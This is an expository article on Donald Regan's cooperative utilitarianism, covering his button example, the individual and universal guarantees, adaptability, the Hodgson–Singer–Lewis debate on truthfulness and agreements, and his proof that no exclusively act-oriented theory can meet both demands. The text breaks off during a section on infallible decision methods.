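# Cooperative utilitarianism: Donald Regan's theory and the coordination failures of act and rule utilitarianism

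## Two demands on a theory that several people follow

In utilitarian moral theories, whether conduct is right depends on how good its results are. Cooperative utilitarianism, which Donald Regan proposed in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), is a utilitarian theory for cases where the results depend on what several people do. Regan argued that every established version of utilitarianism falls short in at least one of two ways. Either a person who follows it perfectly can do less good than they could have, or a group whose members all follow it perfectly can do less good than the group could have.

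In his main example, Whiff and Poof are the only agents in their moral universe. Each can either push a button or leave it alone, and neither can influence what the other does. The table gives the value of the whole world that results from each combination of choices.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

Each cell holds one number for how good the outcome is overall, rather than separate numbers for Whiff and Poof, who have no conflict of interest.

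Suppose neither Whiff nor Poof pushes. If either one alone had pushed, the value would have dropped from 6 to 0. So each does the best thing available given what the other does, yet the outcome is worth 6 when it could have been worth 10. If both had pushed, each would also have done the best thing available given what the other did. Everyone agrees that Whiff and Poof should both push, but there is dispute over whether a given moral theory requires them to.

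Regan credits the philosopher Allan Gibbard with an essentially identical example in a 1965 article, and he notes that Jordan Howard Sobel and Gerald Barnes had since made the same point about people who judge each act separately. Regan thought the literature lacked a list of the general properties that a utilitarian theory ought to have and a systematic check of which theories have them. Writers had spent their effort, often inconclusively, on what particular theories require in particular cases.

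### The dispute before 1980

Utilitarians had long disagreed about what to judge by its results. Act utilitarians judge the single act, which they consider right if and only if no other act open to the agent would have better consequences in the circumstances. Rule utilitarians judge kinds of act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* illustrates the difference with John Wilkes Booth's assassination of Abraham Lincoln, an individual action, and killing, a type of action.

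Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, called the second view "restricted" utilitarianism. On this view, an agent judges actions by rules and judges the rules by their consequences. The agent considers a particular act's own consequences only when two rules conflict over it or no rule covers it. Utilitarian generalization is closely related but has no code of rules. The agent instead considers what would happen if everyone in a similar position did the same. An act is right if and only if no alternative would have better consequences when done by the agent and everyone in that position.

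Regan judged that the theoretical argument had reached a stalemate by the late 1970s. Each side had tried to adopt the attractive parts of the other's position without giving up its own, and had failed. Their practical advice hardly differed. Act utilitarians recommended rules of thumb and pointed to the power of example. Rule utilitarians conceded that an ideal code must allow for how people really behave, and the generalizers found ways around the stranger results of their principle. The theories were certain to disagree only in artificial cases, or in realistic ones with added stipulations. This is why so much of the argument uses examples about pushing buttons, although Regan held that paying taxes and conserving resources in a shortage often have the same structure.

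Regan explained the stalemate by two intuitions, both based on the general idea that people should do as much good as possible. The first is that a person who does what the correct theory requires should thereby do the most good he or she can in the situation as it stands. The second is that if everybody does what the correct theory requires, they should together do the most good they can. Act utilitarianism draws its appeal from the first intuition, while rule utilitarianism and generalization draw much of theirs from the second. Regan found both equally compelling. He thought that if no theory could satisfy both, morality might not be about producing good consequences at all.

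The economist Roy Harrod had come close to an answer in *Utilitarianism Revised* (1936). He began from what he called the crude utilitarian principle, which judges an act by the effects of that act alone. He observed that some acts, when repeated on many similar occasions, do far more total harm than the harm of one multiplied by their number. A million lies told within a short time and a small area can destroy more than a million times as much confidence as any one of them does. His first refinement, a form of generalization, was therefore to consider what follows if everyone in relevantly similar circumstances acts in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* records that commentators often class Harrod as a rule-consequentialist (a rule utilitarian, on a broad view of what counts as good), and the label is fair for this first refinement.

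It fits the second refinement less well. Harrod asked what a conscientious person should do about a practice such as promise-keeping in a place where most people do not follow it. He proposed, in a passage Regan quotes at length, counting only the gain from all the conscientious people following the practice and asking whether it outweighs the loss that the crude principle finds in the separate acts. Harrod foresaw the complaint that people are only more or less moral, and replied that the relevant group is "people sufficiently moral to act disinterestedly in this kind of case". Such a duty varies with how many people are prepared to share it. On this view, Whiff should push the button if Poof is prepared to push for the sake of the joint result, and should otherwise leave it alone.

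Regan names this passage as a forerunner of his own theory, in which each agent first finds out who else is willing and able to cooperate and then does his or her part in the best plan for that group. He also reports the only serious objection anyone had raised to the passage, which came from Jonathan Harrison, who in the early 1950s dismissed the second refinement as either circular or self-contradictory. The worry is presumably that if Whiff's readiness to push depends on Poof's, and Poof's depends on Whiff's, it is unclear how either can decide first. Regan thought Harrison's conclusion was mistaken but agreed that the difficulty was serious, and he spent two of his hardest chapters on it.

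### Satisfying a theory, and the circumstances of an agent

Regan defined a few terms to turn the two intuitions into claims that could be proved. An agent *satisfies* a theory in a situation if and only if the agent does what the theory requires there. Trying is not enough, and if the theory requires only an act, trying is not necessary either. If Poof does not push, and Whiff does not push because Whiff has fallen asleep, Whiff still satisfies act utilitarianism, which requires Whiff not to push in that case.

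These theories are *objective*, meaning that what they require depends on the facts of the situation and not on what the agent already believes about it. If Poof is not going to push, an objective act utilitarianism requires Whiff not to push, however good Whiff's reasons for expecting Poof to push. In *Utilitarianism and Cooperation*, a critical notice of the book, Sobel (1985) describes its theories as "fully objective" but adds that an agent's beliefs and attitudes can still matter as features of the situation, just as a fear of heights can affect what a climber is able to do. The agent's opinion about what is right or what the facts are does not itself change what the theories require.

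As one variation, Regan allows an objective theory to use true probabilities in the physical world, if there are any that hold whether or not anybody knows of them. If Whiff's button has a real one-in-ten chance of jamming, the theory can take that chance into account, but not Whiff's estimate of it, even if the estimate is perfectly reasonable.

This way of speaking conflicts with a common intuition. A commenter on the blog post *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010) objected that people sometimes act entirely appropriately and miss the best outcome only because they had no opportunity to coordinate. The post's author replied that a person can act rationally and blamelessly and still, through misinformation, fail to do what was in fact best. They were addressing different questions: whether Whiff deserves criticism, and whether Whiff did what the theory requires. Regan's argument concerns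 only the second.

An agent's *circumstances* include other people. If the agent cannot influence someone, that person's actual behaviour is a fixed part of the situation. If the agent can, the fixed part is how that person would respond to each thing the agent might do. Regan calls such facts dispositions to behave, by which he does not mean character, habit or probability. In the button case, neither Whiff nor Poof can influence the other, so each one's behaviour is a given for the other. The low outcome depends on this, because each agent treats the other's failure to push as fixed, and each is right to do so under a test that looks at one agent at a time.

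### Three properties a theory might have

We can now use these terms to define the first intuition as a property, the *individual guarantee* (Regan calls it PropAU). A theory has this property if and only if any agent who satisfies the theory, in any choice situation, produces the best consequences he or she can in that situation. In the buttons example, such a theory must have Whiff push when Poof pushes, which produces 10 instead of 0, and hold back when Poof holds back, which produces 6 instead of 0.

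The second intuition becomes the *universal guarantee* (PropCOP). A theory has it if and only if, whenever all agents satisfy the theory in all choice situations, they together produce the best consequences that any pattern of behaviour could produce. For Whiff and Poof, this means they produce 10 whenever both satisfy the theory. If they can satisfy it while producing 10 but can also satisfy it while producing less, the theory lacks the guarantee. Regan complained that writers on act utilitarianism almost never distinguished the claim that agents can produce the best consequences while satisfying the theory from the claim that they always will if they all satisfy it, and that this had caused much confusion.

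The individual guarantee covers agents one at a time, and the universal guarantee covers only a world in which everyone satisfies the theory. Most groups of well-meaning people fall between these cases, so Regan defined a third property, *adaptability*. A theory is adaptable if and only if, in any situation involving any number of agents, those who satisfy it together produce the best consequences they can by any pattern of behaviour, given how everyone else behaves. If Whiff satisfies an adaptable theory, and Poof does not satisfy it and does not push the button, the result must be 6. If both satisfy it, the result must be 10.

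With only two agents, adaptability adds nothing to the two guarantees, because one agent and all agents are the only groups to consider. It matters once there is a third. Suppose Whiff and Poof have a neighbour with a separate button that would add 1 unit to the value of the world, and the neighbour neglects to push it and so satisfies no sensible utilitarian theory. Whiff and Poof also leave their own buttons alone. Each has done the best that one person could do, so the individual guarantee holds. The universal guarantee does not apply, because not everyone has satisfied the theory. Yet Whiff and Poof have lost 4 units that they could have gained together whatever the neighbour did, and an adaptable theory rules this out.

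All three definitions count only the consequences of the acts that agents choose, and leave out any further effects of how agents reach their choices, such as time lost in deliberation. This restriction makes no difference to the older theories, since none of them prescribes a method of deciding. Regan's own theory does prescribe one, and he admits that it benefits from the restriction.

### What the inquiry leaves out

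Regan studies what happens when agents satisfy a moral theory, though he concedes that no population will ever do so perfectly. One might object that a theory should therefore be judged by what happens when ordinary people accept it or try to live by it. Regan's first reason for studying satisfaction anyway is that it is tractable. One can prove things about what follows when agents do what a theory requires, but he thought little could be said in general about what follows when they merely try. He also thought satisfaction mattered more in choosing between theories. If a theory is hard to apply, the remedy is to supply rules of thumb. Anyone who instead redesigns the theory around people's mistakes loses sight of the behaviour it was supposed to call for.

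Regan did not claim to have settled the point. A full defence, he said, would raise the question of whether people discover morality or invent it, and he had no space for that. He relied instead on the observation that most recent work had made the same assumption without getting far. The choice mostly disadvantages rule utilitarians. Clear rules may be easier to teach, may strengthen people's resolve, and may spare them from weighing trivial consequences at every moment, but Regan set these benefits aside because they come from accepting a theory. A rule utilitarian who relies on them can therefore grant everything he proved about satisfying a theory without being persuaded to abandon rule utilitarianism.

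Regan also declines to say which consequences are good. The word "utilitarianism" once implied that pleasure is the only good and pain the only evil, and he thought the doctrine more plausible without that restriction. "Consequentialism" would have been a more precise name, but he kept the older word because it was familiar. The 10, the 6 and the zeros can therefore measure happiness, knowledge, fairness or some mixture. The difficulty remains whatever the numbers measure, provided that Whiff and Poof rank the outcomes the same way.

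## Why judging each act separately permits a worse joint result

Act utilitarianism has the individual guarantee almost by definition, since it always requires the act with the best consequences in the circumstances. To test whether it also has the universal guarantee, we can take each combination of choices in the button case and ask what would have happened if only Whiff or only Poof had acted differently.

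| What they do | Value | Value if Whiff alone had acted differently | Value if Poof alone had acted differently | Who satisfies act utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both push | 10 | 0 | 0 | Both |
| Only Whiff pushes | 0 | 6 | 10 | Neither |
| Only Poof pushes | 0 | 10 | 6 | Neither |
| Neither pushes | 6 | 0 | 0 | Both |

Both agents satisfy act utilitarianism when neither pushes as well as when both do, so the theory lacks the universal guarantee.

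Regan calls a theory "indeterminate" if, in some situation, all the agents can satisfy it in more than one way and these ways differ in value. If we know only that Whiff and Poof both satisfied act utilitarianism, we cannot work out what they did or how much good came of it. They can end up with 6 without making any mistake by act-utilitarian standards, so this problem differs from the old complaint that act utilitarianism is hard to apply, which concerns people who try to follow it and make mistakes. Gibbard had in effect noticed the indeterminacy, but Sobel and Barnes did not identify it as the source of the problem.

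### Necessary but not sufficient

Although act utilitarianism permits the worse result, it never rules out the best one. To prove this, Regan considers any group whose members together do the most good they can, given how everybody outside the group behaves. Suppose that one member, Smith, does not satisfy act utilitarianism. Then some other act open to Smith would have better consequences, given what everyone else does, and the group would have produced more good if Smith had done it. But the group was already producing the most good it could, so every member must satisfy act utilitarianism.

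The proof holds even if Smith's change of behaviour causes other members to change theirs, because the consequences of Smith's act include whatever it leads other people to do. The reasoning also works for several members at once. If a group is doing its best, no part of it could do better while the rest carried on as before.

So the best joint result requires everyone to satisfy act utilitarianism, but the button case shows that this is not sufficient. Regan thought both sides of the published debate had missed this distinction. Critics saw that act utilitarians could all do as their theory required and still fall short, and concluded that the theory sometimes made the best result impossible. Defenders concluded that the theory guaranteed the best result because it always allowed it.

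The proof also shows that wherever a best pattern of behaviour exists, everyone satisfies act utilitarianism in it. This answers a possible objection that Regan had never seen anyone press: since each person's duty depends on what the others do, there might be cases in which no pattern lets everyone satisfy the theory at once. The economist John Harsanyi had asserted in passing that such cases sometimes arise unless people randomize, but Regan suspected that he had been thinking of games in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

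### Why this is not a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two people has an option that serves their own ends at least as well as the alternative, whatever the other does. Yet if both take that option, both do worse by their own standards than if both had chosen the alternative. Critics often argued that act utilitarianism leads to the same kind of result, usually with the example of a lawn. One person who cuts across it saves a little time and does no noticeable damage, so act utilitarianism seems to require each person to cross. If everyone crosses, the grass dies, and the loss outweighs all the time saved.

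The argument wrongly infers that if act utilitarianism requires me to cross when nobody else is crossing, it also requires me to cross when everybody else is. In Regan's example, Charlotte and Emily can each cross a lawn worth 10 units. One crossing does 3 units of damage, a second destroys the remaining 7, and each crossing brings a separate benefit of 4. The total is 10 if neither crosses, 11 if one does and 8 if both do. If both cross, neither satisfies act utilitarianism, because either could have raised the total from 8 to 11 by staying off. Both satisfy it only when exactly one of them crosses, which is the best result available.

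With a larger crowd, act utilitarianism is again indeterminate. Suppose that a hundred people want to cross a lawn and that fifty crossings are enough to kill the grass. If all hundred cross, nobody could save any of it by staying off, so everybody satisfies act utilitarianism. Everybody would also satisfy it in the best pattern, in which only a few cross, so the theory permits the ruined lawn without requiring it.

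Regan argued that a critic cannot consistently hold both that many crossings ruin the grass and that no single crossing ever makes a difference, however many other people cross. The effects of successive crossings add up to the overall effect, so they cannot all be zero if the overall effect is a large loss. When Charlotte crosses, the total rises by 1, and when Emily follows, it falls by 3, for an overall change of −2. Regan was less confident about damage too slight for anyone to perceive, and called the question of how imperceptible differences add up to perceptible ones "a certified stumper". He suggested that at some point one more crossing must at least change the probabilities of how people react to the sight of the lawn. He was not entirely happy with this answer, because it committed him to objective probabilities, an issue he would rather have left open.

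He also proved that no prisoner's dilemma can arise among people who all aim at the same overall good. Suppose each person has an act that produces at least as good an overall result as any alternative, whatever the others do. If people switch to these acts one at a time, from any starting pattern of behaviour, no switch can make the overall result worse, so the final pattern is at least as good as the first. In a prisoner's dilemma, the final pattern would have to be worse than some starting pattern, which can happen only if people have different aims.

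The button case can also be described in game theory using the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only his or her own choice. If every player's payoff is the value of the whole world, and nobody randomizes, the Nash equilibria are exactly the patterns in which everyone satisfies act utilitarianism. Whiff and Poof are playing a coordination game with common payoffs and two equilibria, worth 10 and 6. Both players prefer the one worth 10, but the one worth 6 fits the definition of a Nash equilibrium equally well. This gap is one motive for theories of team reasoning, in which each player starts from what the group should do.

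### Crediting each contributor with a share

The proof that the best pattern always satisfies act utilitarianism relies on counting only the difference that one person's act makes, given what the others do. Regan calls this the marginal approach. Peter Singer favoured the contributory approach in *Is Act-Utilitarianism Self-Defeating?* (1972). Suppose sixty people out of a hundred are enough to produce a benefit, and eighty take part. No single participant makes a difference, because the other seventy-nine would have been enough. Singer worried that, on the marginal approach, the benefit would have no connection with anybody's action. On the contributory approach, each of the eighty gets credit for an equal share of it.

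Regan gave two examples of how judging each act separately can permit a worse joint result. Each has a hundred agents, at least sixty of whom must take part to produce a joint benefit. Anyone who does not take part can produce 1 unit alone.

In one example, the joint benefit is worth 110 units and ninety-nine people are already taking part. If Jones joins them, Jones gets credit for a hundredth of 110, or 1.1 units. That is more than the 1 unit Jones could produce alone, so the contributory approach requires Jones to join. But sixty participants were enough to secure the benefit, so Jones adds nothing by joining, and the total is 1 unit lower than if Jones had acted alone.

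In the other case, the joint benefit is worth 50 units and exactly fifty-nine people are taking part. If Jones joins, Jones gets credit for a sixtieth of 50, or about 0.83 units. That is less than the 1 unit lost by joining, so the contributory approach requires Jones to stay out, even though joining would add 50 units.

An act utilitarian should find both verdicts unacceptable, and Regan saw no need to accept the approach that produces them. The eighty people's acts together explain the benefit, and any sixty of them would have been enough to produce it. Act utilitarianism can be stated without dividing the credit among these people. Under the theory, an agent should choose an act that would lead to a future at least as good as the one that would follow from any other available act.

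Sharing out the credit does not remove the indeterminacy either. In the example with 110 units, the best possible total is 150, which results when sixty people produce the joint benefit and the other forty produce 1 unit each. But any one of the forty could get credit for one sixty-first of 110, or about 1.8 units, by joining in, so the contributory approach requires each of them to do so. Everyone satisfies it only if all hundred take part, for a total of 110, or if nobody does, for a total of 100. Marginal act utilitarianism also permits the outcome in which nobody takes part, but it permits the best outcome too. Regan used a more complicated example to make the same point, that the best pattern of behavior may be one in which some people violate the contributory approach.

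### The claim that pushing is obvious

Many readers will feel that Whiff and Poof would both push if each knew the values in the table and knew that the other knew them. J. L. Mackie made this case in *The Disutility of Act-Utilitarianism* (1973). He pointed out that such agents are on the same side, unlike the opponents game theorists usually discuss. If they are rational, well-meaning and well-informed, he argued, "They will act, even independently, as if their choices were concerted."

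Regan, who was an act utilitarian when he began the book, understood the appeal of Mackie's argument, but he replied that Mackie never mentions the act-utilitarian principle in it. Mackie may be right about what sensible people would do, but the question is whether act utilitarianism requires them to do it. If Poof for some reason does not find pushing obvious and does not push, act utilitarianism still requires Whiff not to push. Pushing is obvious to common sense, but a defender still has to show that common sense and act utilitarianism agree. Appealing to the symmetry of the situation does not show this, because act utilitarianism can require people in the same position to act differently.

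In a case from Barnes, which Regan made more precise, a dictator rules a thousand people. If 500 of them rebel at once, he falls. If fewer do, he executes them and stays in power, and his secret police catch anyone who tries to organize a revolt. Barnes observed that if nobody rebels, everybody satisfies act utilitarianism, since no one person could bring the dictator down. In response, Jan Narveson tried to explain how the right behaviour might spread by example. He proposed that somebody should start by running through the streets with a gun.

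This works only if other people follow. They will not follow if they are selfish, so Narveson must assume that everyone wants to do what act utilitarianism requires. They will also not follow if each believes that the others are selfish, so he must assume that everyone knows about everyone else's good intentions. He must also assume that they all know what a successful revolt would achieve, that they all know that they all know this, and so on. Even these assumptions do not show that seeing one armed rebel would lead 499 others to join. Regan suspected that Narveson thought a population like this would obviously revolt anyway, in which case the first rebel's example makes no difference. A stronger version of the argument adds that each person is certain to do what act utilitarianism requires whatever the others do, but we are not entitled to assume this in either Barnes's case or the button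 case.

### Treating the other's choice as a coin toss

Suppose Whiff has no idea what Poof will do, and therefore treats Poof's pushing and not pushing as equally likely. Pushing then has an expected value of 5 (half of 10 plus half of 0), and not pushing has an expected value of 3 (half of 0 plus half of 6). So Whiff pushes, Poof reasons the same way, and together they get 10.

This works because a lone push is worth the same whoever makes it. That value adds the same amount to both of Whiff's averages, so the comparison depends only on the 10 and the 6. Regan removed this equality by changing only the value of a lone push by Whiff, from 0 to 5.

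| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 5 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

Whiff now expects 7.5 from pushing and 3 from not pushing, so Whiff pushes. Poof expects 5 from pushing and 5.5 from not pushing, so Poof does not push. Together they get 5, which is half the best possible result and less than if neither had pushed. Poof also violates act utilitarianism, which requires Poof to push if Whiff does.

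Even in the original case, the defence does not fit the theory it is meant to support. It cannot rely on what Whiff believes about Poof, because those beliefs are irrelevant in an objective theory. Treating Poof's choice as a coin toss whatever the facts are would be bad advice whenever Whiff knows what Poof will do. The defence could instead mean that there really is an even chance that Poof will push, but nothing in the example supports this.

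### Whether an agreement would help

Whiff and Poof could try to agree beforehand, but people in their position often cannot talk, and sometimes discussion would not be worthwhile. Regan argued that even if they could easily talk, an agreement might not be enough. Suppose they agree to push and then go to their separate buttons. Each should keep the agreement if the other keeps it and break it if the other breaks it. So if both break it, both satisfy act utilitarianism, and they still get 6.

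Under an objective theory, expectations matter only if they affect what people do or the amount of good that results. So even if the agreement gives each of them a reason to expect the other to push, we still need to know whether an agreement between act utilitarians must change how they behave.

D. H. Hodgson argued in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967) that act utilitarians could not make use of agreements or even truthful speech. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15 Singer, “Is Act-Utilitarianism Self-Defeating?”* sets out his reasoning. Perfect act utilitarians tell the truth only when doing so has the best consequences, and telling the truth does good only if the listener expects to hear it. The listener, who knows all this, will expect the truth only if the speaker has a reason to tell it. But the speaker has a reason only if the listener already expects the truth, so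 neither the reason nor the expectation can arise without the other. The same argument applies to promises.

*Utilitarianism and communication* (Pruss 2022) illustrates the problem with an example. Alice and Bob are perfectly rational and always do whatever they expect to have the best results. Bob is walking to Megara and comes to a fork. Both paths lead there, but one has a man-eating lion on it. Alice knows which one, and both of them know all these facts. Suppose Alice tells Bob that the lion is on the left. On Hodgson's reasoning, Bob learns nothing from this, because Alice would have a reason to tell the truth only if Bob were already inclined to believe her.

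Singer replied that a statement can be true in only one way but false in many. So if I tell you which bus to take, a true answer is more likely to help you than a false one, even if there is only an even chance that you will believe me. MIT OpenCourseWare counters with questions that have only two answers, such as whether there is a late train on Monday evenings. Bob's question is of this kind, so if he is as likely to reverse what Alice says as to accept it, a lie would serve him as well as the truth.

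Singer and Mackie both thought that the slightest initial tendency to believe a speaker would be enough to establish secure trust. The speaker, knowing of this tendency, would have a little more reason to be truthful, which would give the listener a little more reason to believe, and so on. Mackie imagined two people about to collide on a pavement. If one calls out "Go to your left!", the other will obey, knowing that they both want to get past safely.

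Regan objected that this initial tendency may not exist. Singer considered whether a listener would believe or disbelieve a remark, but overlooked that the listener might ignore it. We take Mackie's shout as an instruction because we live among people who use speech to communicate. In a world where nobody did, it would be more reasonable to suppose that he was exercising his throat. Regan agreed that Singer and Mackie had refuted Hodgson's claim that act utilitarians could never benefit from agreements, but he denied that act utilitarians must be able to benefit from them.

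David Lewis's *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness* (1972) identified the flaw in Hodgson's argument more exactly. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Lewis replied that Hodgson had tacitly assumed that his utilitarians could reason only from the premises he gave them in describing the example. Real act utilitarians know more than that. Alice and Bob might know, for instance, that people in their town have usually told the truth about lions. Lewis also noted that systematic lying in English would be systematic truthfulness in a different language, "anti-English", in which every sentence has the opposite truth conditions. Bob would be equally safe in either language if he and Alice used the same one.

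Gibbard returned to the question in 1978. As the philosopher Adrian Piper explains in *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, he and Lewis both relied on precedent. If people have solved a similar problem before, by chance or by agreement, each has a reason to expect the others to solve the new one in the same way, and the closer the similarity, the stronger the reason. Piper objects that this begs the question. In a society whose only public principle was act utilitarianism, no precedent could arise, because the principle could not justify the earlier regularities that a precedent requires. People there would face an almost unlimited range of equally weighted options rather than a choice between two.

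Piper's objection is strong against a society that must build its practices from nothing, but much weaker against people who already have a language and a history of dealing with each other. Lewis needs only the possibility of such people to answer Hodgson. But precedent does not give act utilitarianism the universal guarantee, because it can favour the wrong pattern. Regan imagined Whiff and Poof facing their buttons twice. The first time they cannot talk, and neither pushes. Before the second time they agree to push. Each now has some reason to expect the other to keep the agreement, and some reason to expect the other to repeat what worked before. We cannot say in general which reason will be stronger, and any reasoning about each other's expectations that strengthens one may equally strengthen the other.

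### Known act utilitarians and the threat of punishment

Hodgson made a parallel argument about punishment, which Regan thought more fundamental. Act utilitarians want to coordinate with each other, whereas criminals don't want to cooperate with the people who threaten them. Regan considers a dictator, Rex, who everyone knows is an act utilitarian and who would punish only to deter later crimes. If the number of opportunities for crime is fixed and known, punishing the last crime would deter nobody, so Rex will not do it. Everyone knows this, so punishing the second-to-last crime would deter nobody either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier crime.

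Each step in this argument depends on Hodgson's unstated assumption that nothing Rex does will affect what people expect him to do next. If their expectations could not change, punishment would cause suffering for no purpose, and act utilitarianism would be right to forbid it. If they can change, Rex can punish some early offences, and people will learn to expect punishment for later ones. Regan admitted that he had not proved that act utilitarians can influence expectations this way, but he pointed out that people in general do and asked why act utilitarians should be different. He fully worked out his reply only for an open-ended series of crimes, arguing that real offenders cannot tell which opportunity will be the last.

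Rex can therefore satisfy act utilitarianism by punishing, but he can probably also satisfy it while hardly ever punishing. If he has always let offenders go, punishing one will do little to make people expect him to punish others, so each time the best he can do is let the offender go.

The same applies to agreements. Where most people keep their agreements, act utilitarianism may require Whiff to keep this one even if Poof breaks it, because supporting the general practice matters more than the loss on this occasion. But if most people ignore their agreements, keeping one has almost no effect on what anyone expects, so act utilitarianism requires Whiff to ignore it too.

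Norbert Hoerster suggested in 1973 that we should consider the effect of Whiff's keeping all agreements, not just one. As Hoerster recognized, this could establish trust only among people who deal with each other regularly. It also treats all these decisions as a single choice, but Whiff cannot make tomorrow's decisions today. If Whiff is going to break the later agreements, there may be little point in keeping this one. A single person can therefore face the button problem with his or her later self.

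Most people keep their agreements, and act utilitarians can take advantage of this. Regan regarded this as only a happy accident from the point of view of their theory. He argued that if the practice is so useful, an adequate theory should ensure that people keep agreements, rather than depend on their already doing so. A defender could add a principle that requires people to keep agreements, but the theory would then no longer rest only on the consequences of each act.

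## The proof that no theory about acts alone can meet both demands

Act utilitarianism has the individual guarantee but not the universal one. A theory can also have the universal guarantee without the individual one. The best-pattern rule requires each agent to do their part in the pattern of behaviour that would be best if everyone followed it, whatever others in fact do. If Whiff and Poof both satisfy this rule, they push and get 10. But Whiff must push even if Poof does not, which produces 0 when holding back would have produced 6. Regan proved that no theory can have both guarantees if it only tells people which acts to do.

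### Theories that only pick out acts

Act utilitarianism, rule utilitarianism and generalization each take the acts open to Whiff in the button case, pushing and not pushing, and pick out one or both as acceptable. Whiff satisfies the theory if and only if Whiff does an acceptable act. When Poof does not push, act utilitarianism accepts only not pushing and generalization accepts only pushing. Whiff's reasons for doing the act and way of deciding on it make no difference under any of these theories.

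Regan calls such theories *exclusively act-oriented*. He contrasts them with a version of rule utilitarianism that requires people to try to satisfy the rules that it would be best for everyone to try to satisfy. Someone who tries and fails still satisfies this theory, whatever they end up doing.

One might object that trying is also an act. Regan replied that "pushing" describes fairly specific behaviour, in terms close to the features that produce its consequences, whereas "trying to satisfy the best rules" does not. He admitted that he could not draw this line precisely. Trying to high-jump seven feet, for example, is as specific as pushing a button, and the attempt itself might do some good, such as when a young athlete films it to review with a coach.

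Because of these borderline cases, Regan never defined exclusive act-orientation in general. Instead, he stated a condition that any such theory must meet in the button case, where it is clear what the acts are. Whatever Poof does, the theory must pick out a non-empty subset of {push, not push}, and Whiff satisfies the theory if and only if Whiff does an act from that subset. The same must hold for Poof, whatever Whiff does. The subset may depend on what the other agent does, and it may contain both acts, which leaves the agent free to choose. It cannot be empty, because each agent must either push or not push.

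### The proof

Suppose that some theory T meets this condition and has both guarantees.

1. Suppose that Poof does not push. By the condition, there is a non-empty subset of {push, not push} such that Whiff satisfies T if and only if Whiff does an act from that subset.
2. If the subset included pushing, Whiff could satisfy T by pushing. This would produce 0, when not pushing would have produced 6, so T would lack the individual guarantee. The subset therefore does not include pushing.
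3. Since the subset is not empty, it contains not pushing and nothing else. So if Poof does not push, Whiff satisfies T simply by not pushing.
4. The same reasoning applies with the roles reversed. If Whiff does not push, Poof satisfies T simply by not pushing.
5. Now suppose that neither pushes. Both satisfy T, but they produce 6 when they could have produced 10. So T lacks the universal guarantee, which contradicts the assumption that it has both.

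Step 3 depends on the assumption that T is exclusively act-oriented. The individual guarantee implies only that, when Poof does not push, Whiff cannot satisfy T by pushing. Without the assumption, T might also require something else of Whiff, such as finding out whether Poof is willing to cooperate. Whiff might then fail to satisfy T even while not pushing, and we could not conclude that both agents satisfy T when neither pushes. An exclusively act-oriented theory cannot add such a requirement.

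The conclusion still holds if T makes Whiff's duty depend on how Poof decides. Regan's condition allows such a theory, since it rules out only requirements about an agent's own way of deciding. But suppose that Whiff and Poof each flip a coin, taking tails to mean not pushing, and both coins come up tails. The individual guarantee means that T must require Whiff not to push here, whatever it would require if Poof had decided in some other way. Whiff therefore satisfies T, even though Whiff was only following a coin. The same is true of Poof, and they again get 6.

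Utilitarians had often attacked a rival theory by describing a case in which it has an unappealing result. Regan's proof shows that every exclusively act-oriented theory has such cases, if unappealing results include both requiring an act that does not have the best consequences and allowing everyone to satisfy the theory while producing a worse joint result than they could have. A counterexample to one theory is therefore not enough to support another. Regan considered this less damaging than the old charge that utilitarianism defeats itself, which would mean that the best result is sometimes impossible if everyone satisfies the theory. His proof shows only that an act-oriented theory cannot guarantee the best results for both individuals and groups.

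### Which other cases the proof covers

Both guarantees are claims about all situations, so a single case is enough to show that no exclusively act-oriented theory has both. But if the problem arose only with Whiff and Poof's buttons, it would be easy to dismiss. Regan argued that the same reasoning works in any case that meets three conditions:

- It is clear which acts an act-oriented theory would choose between.
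- Act utilitarianism is indeterminate, so that everyone can satisfy it in ways that differ in value.
- In at least one of the worse patterns that satisfy act utilitarianism, it requires each person to do exactly what he or she does, rather than merely permitting it.

The proof needs something like the last condition. Suppose the outcome is worth 10 if Whiff and Poof both push and 6 otherwise. If neither pushes, both satisfy act utilitarianism, because a lone push would not change the total. But act utilitarianism also permits either of them to push, so a theory that tells everyone to push has both guarantees in this case. Regan noted that his condition is stronger than the proof needs, and he did not look for the weakest sufficient condition.

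He thought that voting, paying taxes, conserving resources, keeping agreements and punishing all plausibly meet these conditions. Suppose that a good candidate needs a thousand votes to win, that voting takes some effort, and that nobody votes. One vote would achieve nothing, so act utilitarianism requires each person to stay at home. Taxes have the same structure if a public service needs payments from most people and almost nobody is paying, and so does saving water if only widespread restraint would keep the supply running. But if each litre saved does more good than the inconvenience it causes, however much other people use, act utilitarianism requires everyone to save water, and there is no worse pattern for the proof to use.

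The proof also applies only to theories that tell individuals what to do. Sobel points out that a theory that places requirements on groups as well can more easily combine versions of the two guarantees.

### Adaptability and the two guarantees

Those who satisfy an adaptable theory do the most good they can as a group. If everyone satisfies it, that group is the whole population, so an adaptable theory has the universal guarantee.

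Deriving the individual guarantee from adaptability takes another step, because adaptability is defined for all the people who satisfy the theory taken together. Suppose Hypatia satisfies an adaptable theory. Then the group of people who satisfy it, including her, is doing the most good it can. Regan had already shown, in defending act utilitarianism, that each member of such a group does the best thing available given what everyone else does, so Hypatia does too. Since adaptability entails both guarantees, no exclusively act-oriented theory can be adaptable.

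But a theory can have both guarantees without being adaptable. Regan's example is a weakened version of cooperative utilitarianism. Each person starts by following the full theory, which involves identifying who else is cooperating. Once they correctly find that somebody is not, they need only satisfy act utilitarianism.

If everyone satisfies this weakened theory, they all keep following cooperative utilitarianism, because nobody has grounds to stop, and they produce the best result. If somebody does not cooperate, each of the others still satisfies act utilitarianism and does the best that one person can. The theory therefore has both guarantees, provided that cooperative utilitarianism works as Regan claims. But it is not adaptable, because Whiff and Poof may both leave their buttons alone once they find that their neighbour is not cooperating.

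### Why an infallible method does not help

Regan's theory prescribes a way of deciding, so comparing it with theories that do not may seem unfair. Act utilitarianism might do just as well if it came with a perfect method. Regan therefore imagined a procedure that always identifies the act that act utilitarianism requires, without taking any time or effort. He then considered a revised theory that requires everyone to use this procedure and do what it recommends.

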